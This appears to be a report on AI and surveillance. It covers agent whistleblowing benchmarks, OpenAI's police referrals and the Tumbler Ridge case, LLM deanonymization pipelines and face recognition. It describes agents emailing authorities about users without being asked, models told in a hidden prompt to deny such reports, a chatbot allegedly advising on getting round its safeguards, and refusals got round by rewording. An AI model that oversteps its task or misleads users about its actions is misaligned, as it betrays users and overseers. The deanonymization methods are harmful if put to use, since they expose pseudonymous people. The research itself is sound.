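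Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reported the employer instead. In 36% of the personal-risk runs, it told a government body that the organisation was monitoring its staff. Some of these emails went to addresses that weren't in the contact list, and one had the subject line "referral: potential surveillance of protected labor activity". Jeong and colleagues suggest that this behaviour could be part of a defence against surveillance. But the model reported employees more often than employers, so a worker couldn't rely on it for protection.

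All of this reporting took place under a system prompt that didn't mention reports but told the agent to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedure. Anthropic first used that wording to test whether two of its 2025 models would act as whistleblowers. A normal office assistant would have no such instruction, so these rates probably overstate how often the same models would report someone in everyday use.

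Two earlier tests looked only at serious wrongdoing. SnitchBench, released in 2025, has four scenarios and counts how often an agent contacts the authorities or the press. WhistleBench, by Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), has five. It also counts files that the agent writes without permission, and it varies the difficulty of the task, the moral wording of the instructions and the tools available. Jeong and colleagues ran four models on both tests and on seven cases made from real emails at Enron. They compared the results with the public-risk part of SurveilBench. These are the rates at which each model emailed a government body:

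| Model | SurveilBench | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Enron emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2% | 100% | 95.6% | 100% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.0% | 83.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9% | 52.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5% | 20.0% | 88.8% | 14.3% |

The paper calls the models' behaviour consistent across these tests, which is a fair description only of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet 4.6 ranges from 0% to 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.5% to 88.8%. The Enron column is also very rough, since 14.3% is one case in seven. For most models the rate seems to depend heavily on the scenario, so one column is not enough to choose a discreet assistant.

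### What agents report when instructed

An employer that wanted reports wouldn't rely on the model's default behavior. Jeong and colleagues therefore had Opus 4.6 rewrite the system prompt over a few rounds to catch more of the reportable scenarios with fewer false reports. They tested each version on Sonnet 4.6 using 54 scenarios, half of them harmless. The process cost less than $12.

The finished prompt instructs the agent to check every document for harm, deception and broken rules, whatever task the user has given it, and sets a low threshold for reporting. The agent reports minor matters to an internal contact and may report serious ones to a regulator.

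With this prompt, nine of the ten models reported in 75% to 97% of scenarios, including three that had reported nobody before. GPT 5.4 mini reported in under 20%. The researchers had tuned the prompt on only one model, so an employer could probably keep the same instructions when it changed supplier. The models also chose more sensible recipients. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro now sent most minor matters to someone inside the organisation. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, told Ball that language models "could just as easily be snitches".

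The prompt doesn't mention job-hunting, politics or religion, but in the personal-risk scenarios Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and the two Gemini models emailed an internal contact in 46% to 84% of runs. An employer could ask an agent in good faith to look for dishonesty and still receive reports about its staff's private lives.

Most models sent no reports about the 27 harmless scenarios, and the others did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers had used the same 27 scenarios to tune the prompt, which weakens this result as evidence of accuracy. Even if the scenarios had been new, a model that made no errors on all 27 could still have a true error rate of about 10%.

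A user would probably not notice from the agent's work that it had reported them. Jeong and colleagues had another model grade the agent's summaries from public-risk scenarios. When the agent had also emailed someone, its summaries scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points lower out of 100. They got noticeably worse only when the agent had written an extra file as well. A user with access to the logs could check every file the agent opened and every message it sent, but few people have the time or expertise to do this.

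The user could also ask the agent whether it had contacted anyone. When the researchers put this to four models as a yes-or-no question, all four answered truthfully every time. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt, which the user couldn't see, telling the agent to answer such questions with a stock sentence about company policy. After that, the models said yes in fewer than 10% of the cases in which they had sent a report.

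All of these tests used folders of synthetic text files. A real work computer also holds images, recordings and years of irrelevant material, and an agent might miss or misread things there. The major developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Jeong and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for one of these, Fable 5, which shows high refusal rates for Anthropic's models on a mix of tasks that includes surveillance. Such refusals might not protect the student in the Cowork demonstration, because the student's adviser asked only for news of "career growth opportunities". The researchers also studied how users might avoid such reports, and the results varied between models.

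If a company is hiding battery fires, most people would want somebody to tell the regulator, and Jeong and colleagues accept that an agent's report of a serious crime could be appropriate. They add that the agent has to monitor people before it can find anything to report, and that this monitoring may itself violate their privacy. An AI company faces the same problem on a far larger scale when it looks for customers who may be planning to kill someone.

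### How OpenAI scans conversations

ChatGPT doesn't contact the police itself. People at OpenAI, the company that runs it, decide whether to do so. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the procedure:

1. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories, as well as reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.
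2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it.
3. In the escalated cases, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

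Step 4 doesn't require a user to state a target, a method and a time. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because someone may be about to commit violence without telling a chatbot all three.

The automated stage is mass surveillance in the sense used here, since it looks for suspects among users in general, while the human stages are targeted. Users can appeal a ban, but the policy describes no way to contest a referral to the police. ChatGPT responds differently to people at risk of harming themselves, pointing them to crisis services. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), since July OpenAI has also alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

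OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say which countries received them, how many concerned a specific victim, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users.

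OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests. If the rates have stayed similar, OpenAI now volunteers tips about violence more often than governments ask it for content.

Reports of child sexual abuse are far more common than either. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for these reports. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but not to search for it. OpenAI makes referrals about violence under its own policy, which it changed after misjudging a case in Canada.

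### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and not told the police.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", so the case fell short of the threshold. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo by two McGill University researchers, adds that the system flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated a referral before the company's leadership decided against it (Owen and Hayes, 2026).

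The attacker used ChatGPT again after the ban, through a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed the account, and the company discovered it after her name became public.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Solomon said afterwards that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", and the justice minister warned that legislation could follow. In O'Leary's letter, which came two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It also said it had already made its referral criteria more flexible and would have reported the account under the new criteria.

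It is unclear when the criteria changed. OpenAI wrote in its letter that it began working with outside experts on them "several months ago", but did not answer when reporters asked for a date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have rechecked old cases against them and found this one. Solomon later asked for a review of past cases, and The Logic reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him reassessments were already under way. Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures.

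Until September, the debate concerned what OpenAI did with the conversations. That month the magazine *Mother Jones* published an article about what ChatGPT had said in them. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises the article's main allegations, that the chatbot discussed violence with the attacker and advised her on getting round its safeguards. The article did not describe its sources. British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covered another media report, which alleged that violent conversations had taken place in the months before the attack.

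If these allegations are true, OpenAI failed to pass on a warning and its own product was also contributing to the danger. In that case, a chatbot that stopped helping would have been a better first defence than a call to the police, and nobody would have had to report anything. OpenAI moved in this direction on 30 October, when it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation if someone keeps fixating on violence, and that it might pause the account if this happened several times. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks.

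### What happened after two referrals

OpenAI says its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Two cases from 2026 give some idea of what a referral can do, though neither shows whether the claim is generally true.

The first case is from Florida. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *USA Today* report, describes a 25-year-old man who began talking to ChatGPT in March about a break-up and later described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. By then he was also threatening her family. Officers checked on her and found that she had kept screenshots of the harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. Police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated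 stalking, and received eight years' probation with no prison sentence.

In the second case, Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

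The Florida case is the stronger argument for referrals because the victim's screenshots independently confirmed the threat and the police could warn and protect a particular person. Nobody can know whether the man would have carried out his plans, but the stalking was already a crime.

In both cases, investigators apparently received only the user's side of the conversation. An officer in Florida said that the file contained the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian lawyer makes the same complaint. Without the replies, a sentence might look like a plan when it was an answer to a leading question from the chatbot, or a line in a story the user had asked it to help write. If the allegations about Tumbler Ridge are right, the replies might also show that the chatbot had encouraged the user, which would be awkward for the company that decides what to send.

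### Whether companies should have a duty to report

A legal duty would take the decision away from the companies. Owen and Hayes want Canada to bring chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues for enforceable obligations because OpenAI gave no plan for keeping the promises it made after the shooting.

The Tumbler Ridge case is the best argument for setting the reporting threshold in law. OpenAI says the conversations in that case fell below its threshold in June 2025 but would have been above it by the following February. The company had changed the threshold on its own, and Canada's government learned of the change only after eight people had died. A threshold in law would apply to every company, and courts could interpret it.

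Supporters can also point to therapists, who in California have had a duty since the *Tarasoff* case in 1976 to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant. OpenAI's reviewers read messages from strangers whom software has picked out from hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction, vent anger or ask about the news. Under those conditions, even a very accurate system will flag many harmless people.

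One argument against a duty to report is that if the law punishes a company for missing a killer but not for reporting an innocent person, the company will report whenever it is in doubt. US banks already work under similar rules, and they send so many suspicious activity reports that, by McKenzie's estimate, hardly anyone reads them. Police would also receive too many reports, and each one they followed up could send officers to the home of an innocent person, such as someone writing a crime novel.

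The Gentle Light's *AI needs clearer standards and transparency, not more police reporting*, which summarises an opinion piece on the Canadian dispute, warns that requiring broader reporting could undermine privacy. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they want help with them, and they may stop if they expect a police visit. People who are serious about violence can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company scans their conversations. A wider duty to report might therefore catch more of the people who talk about violent thoughts but fewer of those who plan violence carefully.

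Referrals also cross borders. The Brazilian case went from a Californian company to the FBI and then to a foreign ministry. Brazil is a democracy with independent courts, but in a country that treats criticism of its leaders as a threat, a duty to report "threats" would cover that criticism too.

No one can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had about eight months to act, but they would have needed legal grounds based on conversations in which OpenAI's reviewers had seen no imminent plan.

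On balance, Tumbler Ridge is a stronger argument for a consistent reporting threshold with outside oversight than for a much lower threshold. The Gentle Light summarises an opinion piece that also supports consistent standards and more transparency, so the two camps are closer than they seem. A duty to report only imminent and credible threats would leave most private conversations alone. It would be fairer if companies had to hand over the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages, and publish the outcomes of their referrals, including the mistaken ones.

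OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. As Rijo points out, the company hasn't said which figures the report will include or committed to breaking down referrals by country. Without knowing what the referrals led to, people outside the company can't judge whether 200 in three months was too many or too few.

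## How AI models work out who wrote something

An AI company that scans conversations usually knows who the user is, because the user has logged in and may pay by card. On most forums and comment pages, someone monitoring the posts sees only a username. Deanonymization means working out the real identity behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account or record. It used to take a skilled investigator hours per account, but an LLM can now do it for a few dollars if the writer has left enough clues.

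### Guessing traits from ordinary posts

A model guesses a writer's traits by combining details in the text with general knowledge. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who ran an early large test in 2023, gave the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at a junction to make a hook turn. Hook turns, which are right turns from the left-hand lane, are common in Melbourne and rare elsewhere. A remark such as "I started secondary school the week of 9/11" can indicate age, since in England it suggests a birth year of 1989 or 1990. Someone who spends every Sunday marking is probably a teacher. The model usually guesses income from occupation and city, so a mistake about either makes the income guess wrong too.

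GPT-4's first guess about a Reddit user's traits was right about 85% of the time in that 2023 test. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoProfiler, a 2025 system that divides the work among four LLM agents, reached 85% to 92% accuracy on pseudonymous accounts. Guesses this accurate can narrow a search, but a whole profile built from them is not reliable. If each guess had a 90% chance of being right and errors were independent, a profile of five traits would contain at least one mistake about 41% of the time.

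Most of these guesses require more patience than skill. Nico Dekens of ShadowDragon, which sells software to investigators, says in MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) that the models are "doing what a competent investigator would do". One exception is working out a writer's native language from their English, which normally takes an expert.

Photographs contain clues to location, such as road markings, plants and utility poles. Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford published a model called PIGEON in 2023 that uses images to estimate where they were taken. More than 40% of its guesses for places around the world were within 25 kilometres of the correct location. It used sets of Google Street View images that together showed the road in every direction, so a cropped holiday photo would be harder to locate.

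### Re-identification before language models

Around 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. An average ZIP code has around 10,000 residents, but there are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date among people under 80, so most residents share their combination with no one else in the ZIP code. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got 63%.

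People's tastes can also identify them. In 2006 Netflix released film ratings by about 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that anyone who knew a handful of a subscriber's ratings and their rough dates could usually find the rest of the record. They also linked records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method gives more weight to films that few people have rated. In the version that Lermen and colleagues adapted, a film that *c* people have rated gets a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so a film with 10 ratings counts nearly five times as much as one with 100,000.

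The Netflix method needed neat tables of ratings and two experts to design it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM agent could identify people without the experts. Using data from 1,000 Netflix subscribers, they gave the agent a few of one person's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and asked it in plain language to find the matching record. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right person 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, and its results varied a lot between runs. With eight ratings, every method scored above 97%.

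Ko and colleagues also studied the search histories that AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of usernames. Reporters identified one user from her searches at the time. A Gemini agent with web access identified 10 people from 40 histories. The researchers chose those 40 because the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up in them, so the rate for a typical history would be much lower.

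### From posts to a name in four stages

More people leave behind years of comments than tables of ratings. Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage method for matching that kind of text. They describe the stages in general terms but withheld their code to limit misuse.

Suppose an attacker has the LinkedIn page of Ruth, a fictional programmer, and wants to find her pseudonymous account on Hacker News, a technology forum. The page says she was a veterinary nurse for ten years and now writes stock-control software for pharmacies in Southampton. Among 89,000 accounts, one called "saltmarsh9" has complained about cancelled Isle of Wight ferries, asked about databases for controlled drugs and once mentioned handling nervous spaniels in a previous career.

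1. **Extract.** An LLM reads each account's posts and writes a short biography. For saltmarsh9 it notes a programmer who works on pharmacy systems, commutes by ferry and used to work with animals. It also summarises Ruth's LinkedIn page.
2. **Search.** Another model turns every biography into an embedding, and software picks out the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to those for Ruth's summary. Saltmarsh9 comes 14th, behind several other programmers from the south of England.
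3. **Reason.** A cheap LLM compares the 100 biographies with Ruth's and picks saltmarsh9, because few programmers have worked with both pharmacies and animals. A more capable model then examines that one pair more closely.
4. **Calibrate.** The second model gives the match a confidence score, say 0.93. The attacker accepts only matches above a chosen threshold. Raising it produces fewer names and fewer mistakes.

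The Netflix method also ranked candidates and applied a threshold, but it could only choose the top-ranked record, which in Ruth's case would have belonged to the wrong person. The third stage lets the attacker correct the ranking.

### What the experiments found

Precision and recall measure how well such a method works. Precision is the share of its identifications that are correct. Recall (unrelated to Microsoft's feature of that name) is the share of the people it is looking for that it correctly identifies. An attacker who names people only when confident can have high precision but low recall.

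Lermen and colleagues first tried a simpler method than the four stages. They gave an agent with web search a summary of a person's posts and asked who it was. They tested it on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that the answers could be checked, and had an LLM remove names, links and usernames first. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. In two smaller Reddit tests, it identified 13 of 25 academics, at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers, at 90% precision.

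The same approach worked on people who had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with names and other identifying details removed. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research, and it gave names for 11 of them. The researchers judged 9 of these names correct, but they could only check by comparing the transcripts with public profiles, because nobody outside Anthropic has the list of participants.

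For the four-stage method they used 987 LinkedIn profiles and the pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Here is the recall at two levels of precision:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Nearly all of the gain at 99% precision came from the reasoning stage. The paper's text gives 33.0% in one place for what appears to be the same test, without explaining the difference. Either figure is hundreds of times better than the older method's.

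The results were much weaker when people had revealed less. In one test, the researchers split the film comments of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from the main film forum and one from smaller ones, and tried to pair them up again using only the films mentioned and what people thought of them. At 99% precision, recall was 2.8%. Recall was much higher for users who had mentioned more films. At 90% precision, the method correctly matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

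A third test split Reddit users' comments by date, with a year's gap between the halves. This time the method could use everything people had written about, and it reached 38.4% recall at 99% precision. For calibration, a model compared proposed matches in pairs and ranked them by the results. The ranking works only for an attacker with many targets, because it needs other matches for comparison.

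### Why real accounts are harder to identify

People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying hard to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people probably reveal more than average, even after an LLM has removed the obvious identifiers. The Reddit tests have a different bias, because two halves of one account are likely to resemble each other more than a person's professional account resembles their anonymous one.

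The researchers expect recall to be lower for real pseudonymous accounts, but argue that a well-calibrated attacker would make no more wrong guesses about them, so a name would be just as trustworthy. But with fewer right guesses, the same number of wrong ones would make each name less trustworthy. The first experiment produced 226 right answers and 25 wrong ones. If more careful users were only a fifth as easy to identify and the number of wrong answers stayed at 25, there would be about 45 right answers, and precision would drop from 90% to 64%.

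*Ai agents unmask anonymous online accounts*, thevergetoday's copy of an article from The Verge, says that basic precautions still matter, such as limiting personal details and sometimes posting outside the waking hours of one's own time zone. It adds that Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, is probably safe. That seems right for someone who kept one identity separate from the start, but few people who post under a nickname have been that careful.

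The number of candidates matters less than one might expect. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these results:

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the rate by about nine percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but the 27% figure is a guess because the largest pool tested had fewer than 100,000 candidates.

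It matters more whether the person is in the pool at all. Ruth may never have had a Hacker News account, in which case any match is wrong. Let π be the share of targets who really are in the pool. Let T be the share of those whom the method names correctly and W the share for whom it picks the wrong account. F is the share of the absent people for whom it names somebody anyway. Then:

Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

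Suppose T is 40%, W is 2% and F is 1%. Precision is 95% if every target is in the pool and 93% if half of them are, but it falls to 28% if only one in 100 is and to 0.4% if one in 10,000 is. When so few targets are in the pool, an attacker has to raise the confidence threshold until F is almost zero, and will then miss most of the targets who are in it.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one in 10,000 people had a match to find, their method would find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. The evidence for this is thin, because that precision allows at most one false match per million absent people, and they tested the method on only about 5,000. They must have seen no false matches at that threshold. But zero false matches in 5,000 is also compatible with a true rate of 6 in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the names would be right. They acknowledge that the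 estimate is unstable when matches are rare.

### Later tests with known answers

Several groups of researchers have tried to identify people from the Anthropic interviews. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University identified 6 of 24 scientists before Lermen's team found its 9, and Ko and colleagues also found 6. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) then searched all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released, most of them with non-scientists, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. That rate is probably a better guide to an ordinary participant's risk than the figures for scientists, who publish papers about the same projects they described in the interviews.

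Because nobody could confirm those matches, Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They picked 822 people who had invited questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. They then had an LLM write a realistic interview for each person. Thirty human judges couldn't tell such interviews from real ones. The best five of fifteen model set-ups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time, and two of those five used open-weight models.

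When the person's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the models were right 91% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the right page. The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high-confidence. Like Lermen's Hacker News users, the people in this test had a public presence, so the test can't show how the models would do on people without one.

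### Naming an author from memory

Three open-weight models in that test identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search. When a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data includes a great deal of text by anyone who writes a lot, so it can sometimes recognise them.

In Piper, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words of an unpublished piece about a Ukrainian television comedy to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Claude named her as the most likely author, and did so again on a friend's computer. ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different well-known writer. Piper has published a great deal, and she didn't think this was impossible. But in Stevens, *claude knows who you are*, the blogger Patrick Stevens, who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, reports the same result with his own writing.

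In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no search, list of candidates or writing samples. The texts included 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. 一水 (2026) explains in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* that the team had them because one of its members had helped to run the conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

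AI models probably rely little on style to identify some authors. A review of a paper on a narrow topic comes from one of the few people who work on it, and a model trained on their papers can make a good guess at which one from the subject alone. Even so, this can expose a reviewer who criticised a senior colleague expecting to stay anonymous.

Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year, though most users post less often than that. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, quotes a figure of 31% for recent Reddit comments, taken from an earlier version of the paper.

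The method fails for writers a model doesn't know. Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by unknown authors, and 20% of stories by authors it rated as moderately familiar. Desai and colleagues found that a model's own rating of how well it knew somebody predicted whether it could recognise their writing. Extra reasoning helped most with people the model knew slightly. Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated a little familiar rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort.

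### Which defences work

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs usually run software that removes names, places and employers. Wen and Li tested this kind of software and several stronger measures on 143 of their transcripts, using twelve model set-ups. They chose only transcripts that at least one set-up could identify, so the starting identification rate is high.

| Measure | Average share identified |
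| --- | --- |
| None | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that earlier attacks had relied on | 35.1% |
| True details swapped for plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Model told not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking protects people less than the averages suggest, because an attacker can try several models. After masking, at least one set-up still identified 85% of the people. A combination of details, such as a job, a project and a date, usually gives a person away, and standard software leaves most of those details in place. Adding false details protected 44 of the 143 people from every model, but it made the transcripts untrue, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

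Telling the model not to identify anyone had the largest effect, but this only protects people from users who leave the instruction in place. The figure also overstates how well it worked, because in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. In 58% of those cases, it still described the person in detail, sometimes including their institution and field.

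An instruction like this may be more useful for preventing accidental identification. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables, one anonymous and one not, that had one person in common. They then asked a harmless question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Without being asked to, Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. With a privacy instruction, Claude's average fell to 7% and it completed nearly as many tasks. But when a user asked it to find a particular customer, the same instruction cut its completed tasks from 99% to 45%.

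AI companies could refuse requests to unmask people or monitor for them. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about his team's study, Lermen doubts that this would achieve much, because summarising a profile, computing embeddings and ranking candidates are ordinary tasks on their own. Some agents refused to help his team, but small changes to the wording got round the refusals, and with open-weight models there is no company to refuse or check requests.

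Lermen thinks platforms could do more in the short term by limiting how fast outsiders can download users' posts and by blocking bulk exports. These measures would make new collections harder to build, but they wouldn't affect the copies already in circulation, which is where his team got its Reddit comments.

Disguising one's writing style gives limited protection. Some services forward users' questions to AI companies without identifying the users. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether writing alone could show which conversations came from the same person. An attacker could re-identify at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of users in a set of coding chats, but only about 10% in a set of general ones. These figures allow a false acceptance rate of 10%, which is far too high for picking one person out of thousands. The paper also found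 that rewriting tools made a negligible difference. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite a text gives only partial protection.

Since the matching depends mostly on what people say, the best protection is to say less about yourself. Lermen suggests asking whether a team of smart investigators could work out who you are from your posts. Keeping accounts separate helps, as does leaving out details such as your employer, your town or an unusual hobby. This is easier for a new account than for one with ten years of comments. Deleting old comments makes them harder to find through a web search, but doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

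## How AI models search camera footage and recognise people

People can choose what they post online, but they can hardly cross a town without cameras recording their face, their clothes and perhaps their number plate. AI models can now match the faces, link sightings of the same number plate and answer plain-language questions about the video.

### How software matches a face

Face recognition uses embeddings of faces instead of texts. It takes four steps:

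1. A detector finds the face in the image, and software rotates and resizes it to a standard position.
2. A model converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the model until two photos of one person give similar lists and photos of different people don't.
3. Software compares the new template with one or more stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score exceeds a threshold that the operator has chosen, the software reports a match. A higher threshold matches fewer strangers but misses more of the right people.

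A passport gate only has to compare the traveller's face with the photo in the passport, which is called verification. Police with a photo of an unknown person need identification, which means searching a gallery of stored faces. The vendor ROC says its software can search 12 million records in 1.45 seconds.

Identification requires a much stricter threshold. If *f* is the chance that two strangers match and *N* is the number of people in the gallery, the chance that someone who isn't in it will match at least one person who is comes to:

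1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

This assumes that the comparisons are independent. With *f* at one in a million, a passport gate would almost never let someone through on a stranger's passport. But a search of a gallery of 12 million faces at the same setting would produce 12 false matches on average. To keep the chance of any false match in a search at 0.1%, *f* would have to be about one in 12 billion.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from many vendors. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) distinguishes identification from "investigation", in which the similarity threshold is zero. The software then returns the closest faces in the gallery however poor the resemblance, even when the person being searched for isn't there. A human reviewer has to decide whether any of them is right.

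The best software makes few errors in these tests. In 2024, NEC's software missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, another vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that it had come first in NIST's search of 12 million police mugshots and had cut its errors by more than 40% since 2025 in a test that matches visa photos with pictures taken at the border.

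NIST noted in 2020 that the low error rates in its face recognition tests came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Street cameras rarely supply images of that quality. If a camera 3,840 pixels wide covers a street 40 metres across, it records 96 pixels per metre, so a face 16 centimetres wide appears about 15 pixels wide. Zooming in to a width of 10 metres raises that to about 61 pixels but leaves out most of the street. In a crowd, people also look down, turn away and block the camera's view of each other.

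### Face recognition on officers' phones

US immigration officers avoid the difficulty of recognising faces from a distance by pointing a phone at the person's face. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used an app called Mobile Fortify since 20 May 2025. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the app can also take contactless fingerprints and read identity documents. It sends the images to Customs and Border Protection, whose vendor is NEC, and displays possible matches. According to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the results include a name, date of birth, nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation.

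The gallery may be far larger than the 200 million images in that headline. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, though one search may not cover them all. According to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App*, people can't decline a scan, and the department keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

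404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) cites conference attendees who said an ICE official told them that officers had used Mobile Fortify more than 200,000 times. That figure doesn't show how many scans identified the person correctly. The department expects the app to make identification faster, but its 2025 inventory listed testing before deployment, independent review and an appeal process as "in-progress" after officers had been using the app for months. The app has made mistakes, and NIST's results for cooperative subjects can't show how often it makes them when officers scan people in the street.

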